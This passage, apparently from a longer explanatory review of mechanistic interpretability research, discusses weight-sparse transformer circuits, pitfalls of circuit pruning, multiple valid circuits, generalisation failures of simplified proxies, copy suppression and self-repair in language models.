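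They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they gave an on-off switch to every node, a small unit such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head. They used gradient descent to adjust the switches, reducing both the loss on the task and the number of nodes switched on. They fixed each switched-off node at its average value over general training text. This is a harder test than using the average over the task's own prompts, because it removes the information those prompts share. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted text equally well.

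One task is to close a string. Python allows either single or double quotation marks around a piece of text, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to decide where to attend and the second neuron's signal as the information to copy. At the end of the string, it attends to the opening mark, copies its type, and so raises the score of the matching closing mark.

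Gao and colleagues checked that each circuit was sufficient by ablating the rest of the model, which left the loss at its target. They checked that it was necessary by ablating only the circuit, which badly damaged performance even though nearly all of the model was intact.

Another circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. Researchers predicted from this that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they also rely on something like an average.

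These are better explanations than the one for GPT-2 small, but they don't meet the strictest standard, causal scrubbing. To meet it, a researcher must be able to replace every supposedly irrelevant value with its value on some other input without harming performance. Gao and colleagues found this much harder to satisfy than replacing values with a constant average. They also interpreted circuits in detail for only three tasks, which they chose because the tasks looked simple, and each circuit took a researcher about a day.

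The other problem is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and can't make good use of scattered ones. Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect models like these to match the most capable ones, so they also began training sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned translations between the two called bridges.

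### Circuits that the model doesn't use

In 2026, Drori repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories, and the main result mostly held. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked interpretable. But Drori found several signs that the pruning method can produce circuits that don't match what the full model does.

One task was to follow a phrase about a named person with the right pronoun, "he" or "she", and a circuit of about 10 nodes was enough. Drori then changed the task so that the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, a rule the model has no reason to have learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word more than 95% probability. It is somewhat reassuring that this task needed more nodes, but 30 is still a tiny part of the model. A small circuit with a low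 loss is therefore not good evidence that the model contains a mechanism for the task.

The circuit for the real pronoun task was also missing a step. In the full model, a head attends strongly from the last word to the person's name. In the pruned model, the same head attends equally to every word, because pruning has removed the nodes that direct its attention. The pruned model still gets the right answer because its remaining nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else, so averaging over the whole sentence works nearly as well.

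Some nodes even had different meanings in the circuit and the full model. In a circuit for choosing between a full stop and a question mark, one node distinguished questions from other sentences, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question. Anyone who labelled the node from its behaviour in the circuit would have been wrong about its role in the model.

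The last check was on a simplified indirect-object task. In "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. Drori pruned the model using only prompts with one man and one woman. On those prompts, a circuit can get the right answer by matching the pronoun to the first name, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The two rules disagree when both people have the same gender. On same-gender prompts, the full model gave the right pronoun a mean probability of 0.81, so it can't have been relying on the wrong rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from random starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached a low enough loss. Many of the resulting circuits used the wrong rule and gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

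Not all of Drori's results apply directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits. Drori set removed nodes to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori later suggested that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. The criticism is also of the pruning method, so sparse training could still make models easier to understand if researchers had a better way to find the circuits.

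### How pruning can cheat

Drori traced part of the problem to normalisation, the step in which a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose that in the full model the stream has size 100 before the last rescaling, and that 50 nodes each add 1 in the direction of the right answer. Their combined effect after rescaling is 50/100, or 0.5. If pruning keeps only five of these nodes and removes so much else that the stream shrinks to size 10, their combined effect is 5/10, which is also 0.5. The circuit therefore appears to reproduce the full effect with a tenth of the nodes.

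One way to prevent this is to rescale the pruned model by the amounts recorded from the full model. In the example, the five nodes would then have an effect of only 0.05. When Drori tried this, circuits had to be much larger to reach a given loss, but they weren't reliably more faithful. More of them handled same-gender prompts correctly in the larger of two models, but fewer did in the smaller one.

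A more general problem is that a search can choose which components to remove so that their effects cancel. Suppose four components add 6, −4, −2 and 2 to the score of the right answer, for a total of 2. A search could keep the last one and remove the other three, whose effects add to zero. The circuit would match the model's score exactly, even though the model depends heavily on the removed components.

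Researchers who split models' weights into simpler parts have encountered a similar problem, and they propose removing random selections of the supposedly irrelevant components instead of all of them at once. In the example, removing only the −4 raises the score to 6, which shows that the component matters. A stricter version searches adversarially for the most damaging selection. This search needs limits, because on any single input it could exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit. One solution is to require the same selection for a whole batch of inputs. Wang and colleagues' search for the worst K was an early test of this kind, though it removed components from inside the circuit, not outside it.

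### Several circuits for one task

Even if researchers closed these loopholes, several circuits might still pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to try every possible explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many parts of the network reproduced its outputs perfectly, and each of those parts had several valid interpretations as a series of logical steps. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" have different steps but always give the same answer.

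A stronger test is to change an intermediate value in the proposed explanation, make the matching change in the network, and check that the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms this way, and both passed perfectly, each in more than one place in the network. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept that more than one explanation passes and ask only that an explanation allow them to predict or control the network, or could require it to pass several kinds of test.

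Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. They found one circuit for the indirect-object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections and shared only 96. With everything else set to zero, each circuit produced the right name every time. After 20 such searches, only 11 connections were common to all the circuits. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single circuit is responsible for the task and that each search finds one of many that would work.

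Their own results give some reason to doubt that these are all separate mechanisms in normal use. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remained. If the second circuit were an independent route to the answer, we would expect the model to keep most of its accuracy. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the rest of the model, when it isn't set to zero, interferes with the second circuit.

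Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of just three connections that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer and one attention head in layer 10 to the output. Judging by its number, the head appears to be one of the negative name movers that Wang and colleagues found working against the right answer. Without the inputs that normally direct its attention, the head may attend equally to every word and lower the score of each name. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the score for "John" would fall further and the circuit would choose "Mary". If so, the circuit uses a method that the full model doesn't, much like the pruned head in Drori's pronoun circuit.

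Chen and colleagues argue that even these three connections aren't essential, since removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. Removing all three from the circuits they had already found cut average accuracy to 52.3%, and new searches that excluded all three found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. Chen and colleagues found good alternatives only after splitting the prompts by the order of the names. This made the task easier, because the right answer within each group is always the first name or always the second, so a circuit can succeed without detecting which name is repeated.

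The choice of target also affects how much the circuits vary. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues looked for circuits that either got the task right or matched the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. The two least similar circuits overlapped by 6% when the target was the right answer and by 34% when it was the model's probabilities. Many circuits can pick the right one of two names, but fewer can also reproduce the rest of the model's predictions.

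Two circuits that look different on a diagram may also use the same mechanism, as the title of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) indicates. Conversely, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and answering science questions, while circuits made of individual neurons are specific to their task. So the overlap between two circuits doesn't show whether they share a mechanism.

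### Explaining one weight at a time

All of these circuits explain a model only on the prompts for one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead took single weights and tried to explain when each one matters across all of a model's training text. They did not search for a set of components to keep, so they could not have selected removals whose effects happen to cancel.

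They first set a weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. They gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each rule was a short computer program that looks at a token and its neighbours. To test a rule f, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and calculated

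recovery = 1 − (L_f − L_0) / (L_removed − L_0)

Here L_0 is the normal loss, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_f is the loss when the weight works only where the rule applies. Recovery is 1 if the rule covers every place where the weight helps. But a rule that always applies would also get 1, so a second calculation let the weight work only where the rule did not apply, which should recover almost nothing. A successful rule had to recover at least 75% of the effect in the first calculation and at most 25% in the second, and apply to no more than half of all tokens.

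One weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters at the Python keywords "import" and "from". Keeping the weight only at those words recovered all of its effect, and keeping it everywhere else recovered none.

The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights with a successful rule. A rule can fit the passages it was based on by chance, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also tested each rule on one new sample of text and then on ten more. For the last column, a rule succeeded only if its average score over those ten samples was reliably high.

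| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These figures match the single new sample. The stricter test lowers every figure but makes the advantage of sparse models clearer. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share a design and training text. The sparse model has about six times as many weights with a reliable rule as the dense one.

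Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that people can explain the great majority of weights in the sparse models, but this includes the weights that are zero, which make up 98% to 99% of the total. Of the weights that do something, at least 85% have no reliable rule. Some of these may have a simple role that the rules couldn't express, because a rule about nearby tokens can't easily describe whether a phrase refers to a person or whether the text is inside an open string.

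Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. The researchers removed weights one at a time, so if two weights can replace each other, both will seem unimportant. Since all the new samples came from the same kind of text as the original passages, the results don't show whether the rules would hold on other kinds of text.

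## Testing a simplified explanation on new kinds of input

Researchers usually fit an explanation to one set of inputs and then check it on similar ones. An explanation that passes this check can still fail on different kinds of input, because its details depend on the data it was fitted to and because what it leaves out may matter only on those other inputs.

Suppose a layer stores one feature as +3 or −3 along one direction, and another as +1 or −1 along a second direction. If each sign is equally common, the variances are 9 and 1. A researcher who keeps only the first direction preserves 90% of the variance but loses the second feature entirely. If none of the researcher's prompts requires the second feature, the simplified model will still match the original perfectly on them.

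### A bracket matcher in four dimensions

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) measured this problem in small transformers. They trained two-layer models on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. The models had to predict which type of bracket closes next. After "( [ ]", the answer is ")", because only "(" is still open.

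The models seem to do this in two steps. The first layer computes the depth at each position, which is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. The second layer attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. For example, after "( [ ]" the depth is 1, so the second layer attends to "(", the bracket that raised the depth to 1.

To find that bracket, the attention head compares a vector for the current position, called a query, with a vector for each earlier position, called a key. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's 32-dimensional keys and queries in two ways. In the first, they used singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA, to find the directions that accounted for most of the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings, and kept only the top few. In the second, they clustered the same vectors into groups and replaced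 each key or query with the centre of the nearest group. Either method produces a simplified proxy, a version of the model that they could run on any string.

They compared the proxies with the original models on several test sets of 20,000 strings. One set reused the training strings' patterns of opening and closing but changed the bracket types, so "([])" might become "{()}". Others had new patterns or deeper nesting than any training string. The original models were nearly perfect on familiar and new patterns and about 75% accurate on the deeper strings.

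With only four dimensions, the SVD proxy made the same prediction as the original model almost 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns it often disagreed with the model, even though the model still got nearly all of them right. Anyone who relied on the proxy would have underestimated how well the model generalises.

The proxies kept the coarse information and lost the fine detail. One prominent direction in the keys and queries encodes whether the depth is odd or even, which is useful because there is always an even number of brackets between a bracket and its partner. When a proxy attended to the wrong position, that position was usually an even number of places from the right one. On the deeper strings, a proxy with eight dimensions failed at some depths just above 10 where the original model succeeded. Friedman and colleagues suspect that the model represents these depths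 with extra directions, which an SVD computed on shallower strings discards.

They also tried a simplification that doesn't depend on data, giving all of the second layer's attention to the highest-scoring key. The simplified model was as accurate as the original on every test set except the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. On those strings, the original sometimes gives the correct bracket the most attention but spreads too much attention over the others. The simplification removes this error, so it overstates how accurate the original is on deeper strings.

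An ordinary random sample of inputs would have been enough to expose part of the gap. Long patterns rarely repeat, so the strings with familiar patterns were all short. Friedman and colleagues checked that length wasn't the whole explanation by also testing short strings with new patterns. When they drew fresh strings in the same way as the training data, nearly all had new patterns, and the results were almost identical to those for long strings with new patterns.

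The results for computer code were more mixed. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time. When the original model predicted a character correctly, the simplified versions matched its prediction less often in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The match rate was not clearly lower for Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because other clues in real code indicate which bracket comes next.

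The gap was largest for closing brackets and for words that had already appeared in the function. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. That head appears to be an induction head, so its extra dimensions seem to matter more for copying in unfamiliar code. All of these models were small, and nobody simplified several heads at once, so the size of the gap in a large model is unknown.

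### Why dimension reduction favours easy features

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, offer a possible reason for these gaps. They trained a small network on lists of 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, to report two features:

easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The easy feature copies one input, while the hard feature is 1 when an odd number of four other inputs are 1. The network learned both perfectly and had a separate output for each, so they were equally important to its behaviour. But the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last layer before the outputs.

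When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components of that layer, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four components. A plot of the first two components shows two neat clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, but no sign that the network computes anything else.

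Part of the reason is that networks learn easy features first. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Networks can also represent a hard feature in more ways, for example through intermediate results. The gap vanished when the researchers both trained on the hard feature first and counted all the variance due to any pattern in the four inputs. Rare features also took up less variance than common ones of equal difficulty.

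The bias can reverse. In one experiment, a ResNet image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. It is safer to conclude that variance is a poor guide to a feature's importance. Sparse autoencoders may have a similar bias, since their training favours reproducing the features with the most variance, but Lampinen and colleagues didn't test this.

### One task or all the training text

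Researchers can also misjudge a component by studying it on only one task. In the indirect-object circuit, two negative name movers lower the score of the right name, and nothing in the task explains why a model would learn to do this. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one of these heads in *Copy Suppression* (2023), using OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data.

They found that the head mainly prevents mistaken copying. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. In the indirect-object task, other heads correctly copy "Mary", and this head lowers the score of "Mary" for the same reason. The head looks harmful in that task only because copying is always right there.

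The weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the 10 whose scores the head lowers most. To measure how much of the head's behaviour they had explained, McDougall and colleagues then removed everything it does except copy suppression. They let it respond only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and only by lowering the score of the token it was responding to. They compared the predictions with those of the intact model, using KL divergence, and calculated

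effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

D_kept is the average divergence when only copy suppression remains, and D_removed is the average divergence when the head's entire direct contribution to the output is replaced with its average value. The result was 76.9% overall and 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where removing the head had the largest effect.

This explanation covers far more text than a circuit for one task, but it is incomplete. It doesn't predict exactly when the head will suppress a token or how strongly, because the test kept the head's real attention to the tokens it was allowed to use. The percentage also leaves out the head's effects through later layers, although most of its effect on the loss is direct. An average over web text could hide rare inputs on which the head does something else.

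### When both names repeat

Wang and colleagues described their indirect-object circuit as finding the names, discarding the repeated one and giving the one that remains. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on prompts like those Wang and colleagues had used to confuse the full model. These prompts add a sentence such as "Mary was happy", which repeats the other name too. Discarding repeated names then leaves no answer, but GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" to "John" about 89% of the time. Another version adds "Mary sat on a bench", so that Mary appears three times.

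The table gives the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", averaged over 200 prompts of each kind. Faithfulness here is the circuit's result divided by the model's, so the ideal value is 1.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary appears once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

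The circuit does better than the model because of the ablation. On the original prompts, only John's name repeats, so the circuit includes connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from a second "Mary". The ablation sets all connections outside the circuit to average values, so on the new prompts the circuit can't detect that Mary's name has repeated, and it always discards John's. The full model detects both repetitions, and one of the heads that steer attention away from repeated names divides its attention about equally between the two names.

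When Nainani and colleagues restored only 10 or 20 more connections from the extra mentions of Mary, the circuit's results fell to 77% and 79% of the model's. The new circuits used the same 26 heads. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is fair for the list of heads, but the three-step method doesn't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. The choice depends partly on order, since the model does better when Mary's name comes first, and one early head attends mostly to whichever name came first.

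### Different circuits for the same task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested many more prompt changes. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks that changed the wording, complexity or subject matter but kept the same rule for the right answer. They found a circuit for each variant, then tested it on other variants of the same task in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A circuit passed if it did about as well as the other variant's own circuit. In 43 of the 136 pairs, each circuit passed on the other variant's prompts. In 86 pairs only one did, and in seven neither did.

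In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object, even though most people would call both the same task.

The totals depend heavily on this task, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. Circuits for continuing a repeated sequence passed in both directions in all nine of their pairs. Each circuit contained only the top 5% of connections, so some failures may be due to small changes in how the connections ranked rather than a different mechanism.

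Using more varied prompts to find a circuit doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes, they got a single circuit for Llama-3.1-8B with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit had combined parts of both. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which connections matter to each one, then finding a separate circuit for each group. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar split within one task in GPT-2 small, where sentence templates fell into two groups with different circuits.

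### Predicting behaviour in advance

A more demanding test is to predict what a model will do on new inputs before running it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, 2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Every valid training string was correctly nested, and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore classify every training string correctly by either checking the nesting or counting the brackets. The two rules give different answers on strings such as "))((", which the researchers kept for testing.

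The researchers used only familiar strings to look for heads whose attention distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened. Models with such a head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the test strings. A similar approach worked for 79 models that turned English statements into questions.

Ablation on familiar strings poorly predicted the bracket models' behaviour on the test strings. Forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the test strings, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Models with one type of nesting-related head followed the nesting rule more often after this ablation. The presence of such a head helped predict that a model would follow the rule, even though the head's attention pattern worked against doing so.

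In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) instead tried to predict which of a language model's answers would be wrong. In one of their five tasks, the model has to judge whether an item's price lies between two limits. Changing irrelevant details, such as replacing dollar signs with lira signs, made the model less accurate. To assess an answer to a new prompt, they copied the intermediate results that matter for the task from that run into runs on familiar prompts. If those runs gave the same answer, the model was probably still using its usual method, and its answer was more likely to be right.

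This improved on earlier methods by an average of 13.84% in AUC-ROC, a measure of how reliably a method ranks right answers above wrong ones. Causal information was therefore more useful here than in Li and colleagues' experiment, but the two groups were predicting different things. Li and colleagues compared models that had learned different rules, while Huang and colleagues compared prompts for models whose methods researchers had already identified. Their technique doesn't predict which wrong answer a model will give.

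### Choosing inputs that could expose a wrong explanation

A researcher with a proposed explanation could choose new test inputs as follows:

1. Write the explanation as a rule that gives an answer for any input. Then write at least one other rule that fits all the inputs so far, such as counting brackets instead of checking their nesting.
2. Find inputs on which the rules disagree, as Drori did for pronouns with sentences about two people of the same gender.
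3. Change one property at a time. If the new strings are both longer and more deeply nested, either change could cause a failure.
4. Compare the explanation with the model's answers, including its mistakes, instead of with the right answers. Otherwise a circuit that outperforms the model will look like a success.
5. If a simplified proxy fails, fit it again with some of the new inputs included, and test it on others. If it now works, the original data were too narrow. If it still fails, the simplification probably discards something the model needs.

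*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, includes six standard checks, one of which is a test on a related task. But researchers can design inputs only for the alternatives they think of. Li and colleagues had planned for two rules, but some of their one-layer models followed a third on the test strings, accepting any string that began with an opening bracket. Those models can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the invalid ones. The researchers noticed the third rule only when they grouped the models by their answers to all the test strings.

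## Removing and joining several parts at once

Even an explanation that holds on new inputs usually covers only one component or one behaviour. To predict what a whole model does, researchers also need to know how the effects of its parts combine. They can remove several parts together and compare the damage with the damage from removing each part alone. They can also join circuits found separately and run them as one.

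### When damage doesn't add up

Let D(S) be the damage from removing a set of components S, such as the fall in the right answer's score. The interaction between components A and B is

I(A, B) = D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B)

If the interaction is zero, anyone who has tested A and B separately can predict the result of removing both.

Suppose A and B are backups for each other. Either can add 3 to the score, but the other then adds nothing. Removing either one alone does no damage, but removing both lowers the score by 3. The interaction is 3 − 0 − 0 = 3, and a researcher who removed one component at a time would conclude that neither mattered. The three connections that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 behave like this, and the interaction between any two of them is more than 60 percentage points of accuracy.

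Now suppose A always adds 2 and B always subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so testing only the pair would miss both effects. Removing A alone has a damage of 2, and removing B alone has a damage of −2 because the score rises. The interaction is 0 − 2 − (−2) = 0, so the two components are independent and testing them one at a time is enough. Wang's writers and cancellers in Pythia-410M come close to this case, with an interaction of only about 0.04.

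In a third case, B subtracts whatever A adds. Removing A alone leaves the score unchanged, because B then has nothing to subtract. Removing B alone raises the score by 2, and removing both leaves it unchanged. The interaction is 0 − 0 − (−2) = 2, which is positive, as it is for backups, even though B cancels A's effect. An interaction therefore shows that two components affect each other's contribution, but it doesn't show how they do so.

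The interaction's size also depends on how damage is measured. In the second case, a researcher who ignored the direction of each change would get an interaction of −4 instead of 0. Or suppose the model chooses between two answers, and A and B each add 2 to the right answer's score relative to the wrong one's. Measured by score, the interaction is 0. But the model gives the right answer a probability of 98% with both components, 88% with one and 50% with neither. Removing either component lowers the probability by 10 percentage points and removing both lowers it by 48, so the interaction is 28 points.

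Larger groups need further tests. If any one of three components can do the work of all three, removing one or two of them has no effect, and only removing all three reveals that they matter. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

### Simon's condition

Nobody can test all of these combinations in a large model, so studying parts separately makes sense only if most interactions are small. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) called systems where this is roughly true "nearly decomposable". In such a system, as *Complex systems* (2011) quotes him, each subsystem's short-run behaviour is approximately independent of the others', and its long-run behaviour depends on theirs only in an aggregate way.

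Simon thought formal organisations were an obvious example. Clerks in a company's accounts department affect one another's work every hour, while the sales department affects them mainly through the month's total sales. Someone could study the accounts department for a week without knowing anything about individual salespeople, and later represent the sales department's effect with a single number.

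The equivalent in a neural network would be groups of components that interact strongly within each group and weakly between groups. One group would affect another only through a few summary values, such as "the name John has appeared twice". A transformer's design doesn't guarantee this separation, because each layer's input is the sum of earlier layers' outputs, and non-linear steps make it less likely. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that Simon's 1962 paper didn't consider causal non-linearity, which makes it hard to separate the influences of connected subsystems.

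Removing single parts of a system may not reveal its modules, even if engineers designed them to be separate. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a simulated MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other researchers had photographed the chip's silicon and worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected. Jonas and Kording treated three video games as the chip's behaviours and removed its transistors one at a time.

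If one game fails without a certain transistor and the other two still run, that game may be the only one of the three that uses some general operation, such as adding two numbers, in a particular way. The transistor is only a switch in that operation, so the failure doesn't show that it is specific to the game. The games differ in the order in which they use the operations, and no single transistor contains that order. Removing every pair of transistors would take about 6.2 million more tests per game, and every group of three about 7.2 billion. Someone would still have to work out from an enormous list of failures that the chip adds.

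### Components that compensate

Language models have large interactions of the kind that backups produce, such as those from the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

Researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how far that score falls when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and let later layers respond. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. It should have been at least as large, because any later layer that relied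 on the missing output should also have done worse.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recorded every layer's direct effect before and after they replaced one attention layer's output. In one example, when they replaced the output of attention layer 18, the contribution of attention layer 20 grew. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Some later MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less once the attention layer had stopped raising it, like component B in the third case above.

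At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Suppose A normally adds 4 to the score and B adds 1, but B adds 3.8 when A is removed. B's increase of 2.8 restores 70% of the 4 lost with A. Removing A therefore lowers the score by 1.2, removing B lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 5. The interaction is the difference between 5 and the sum of the two separate drops, which is 2.8, the same amount that B restored.

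In a real model several layers respond at once, but McGrath and colleagues removed only one layer at a time. They say researchers would have to remove several together to find out whether the second attention layer replaces only the lost score or also the information the first layer would have passed on.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues had guessed that backup heads were caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so there must be another cause. It isn't obvious why a model would learn to compensate for the loss of parts that are never removed in normal use.

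Some results are more encouraging for anyone who wants to study parts separately. The attention layers' contributions hardly changed, except for the layer that compensated. McGrath and colleagues describe the layers as fairly loosely coupled, since removing one affects only a few later ones.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed individual attention heads and measured the effect on samples of general training text, up to a million tokens per model. They defined self-repair as

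self-repair = Δscore − Δdirect effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. One study measured this for each head on the 2% of tokens where the head had its largest direct effect, and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families.

The rest of the model rarely compensated fully for a removed head, and the amount of compensation varied enormously from one token to the next. Sometimes the model made up for almost none of the head's contribution, and sometimes for more than all of it, so that removing a useful head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relation to the damage from removing the head. The interaction between two components therefore depends on the text, so researchers can't describe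 it with a single measurement.

Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair where no later component could have been responsible. In Pythia-1B, the attention heads and the MLP in a layer run side by side, so nothing comes after a head in the last layer except the final normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream a little smaller, so normalisation increases all the other contributions, as it did in Drori's pruned circuits. If S is the size before the removal and S′ the size after it,

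Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × Δdirect effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to a score of 15, and removing it makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3, and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component's output has changed.

For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of tokens when the head's output was replaced with output from other text, on 99% when it was replaced with an average, and on all tokens when it was replaced with zero. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30%, but the figure is rough. They describe it in one place as a share of a head's direct effect and in another as an upper estimate of the share of self-repair. They advise readers to treat it as a sign that the effect is substantial.

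Much of the rest came from a small number of MLP neurons that had been partly cancelling the head's output and stopped when the head was removed. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron often made up for a tenth of one head's direct effect. But different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A researcher listing the neurons that interact with that head would need a separate list for each kind of text.

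Rushing and Nanda don't think self-repair ruins the search for circuits. To find a circuit, researchers only need to know whether a component matters, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when self-repair hides most of their effect. Researchers could still miss components that are near the cut-off, or that are completely self-repaired on a narrow set of prompts. Previous-token and induction heads may be easier to study because they don't appear to be self-repaired, although Rushing and Nanda call this evidence anecdotal.

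The name "backup" describes a head's role in one particular task. On general text, Rushing and Nanda found cases in which the backup name movers copy names with no heads removed. The backups also copied names when given the residual stream that the ordinary name movers read. One explanation is that both kinds of head respond to a signal that a name is needed, and that the earlier heads normally cancel this signal once they have supplied the name. Removing the earlier heads would then leave the signal in place for the later ones.

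### Corrections in normal use

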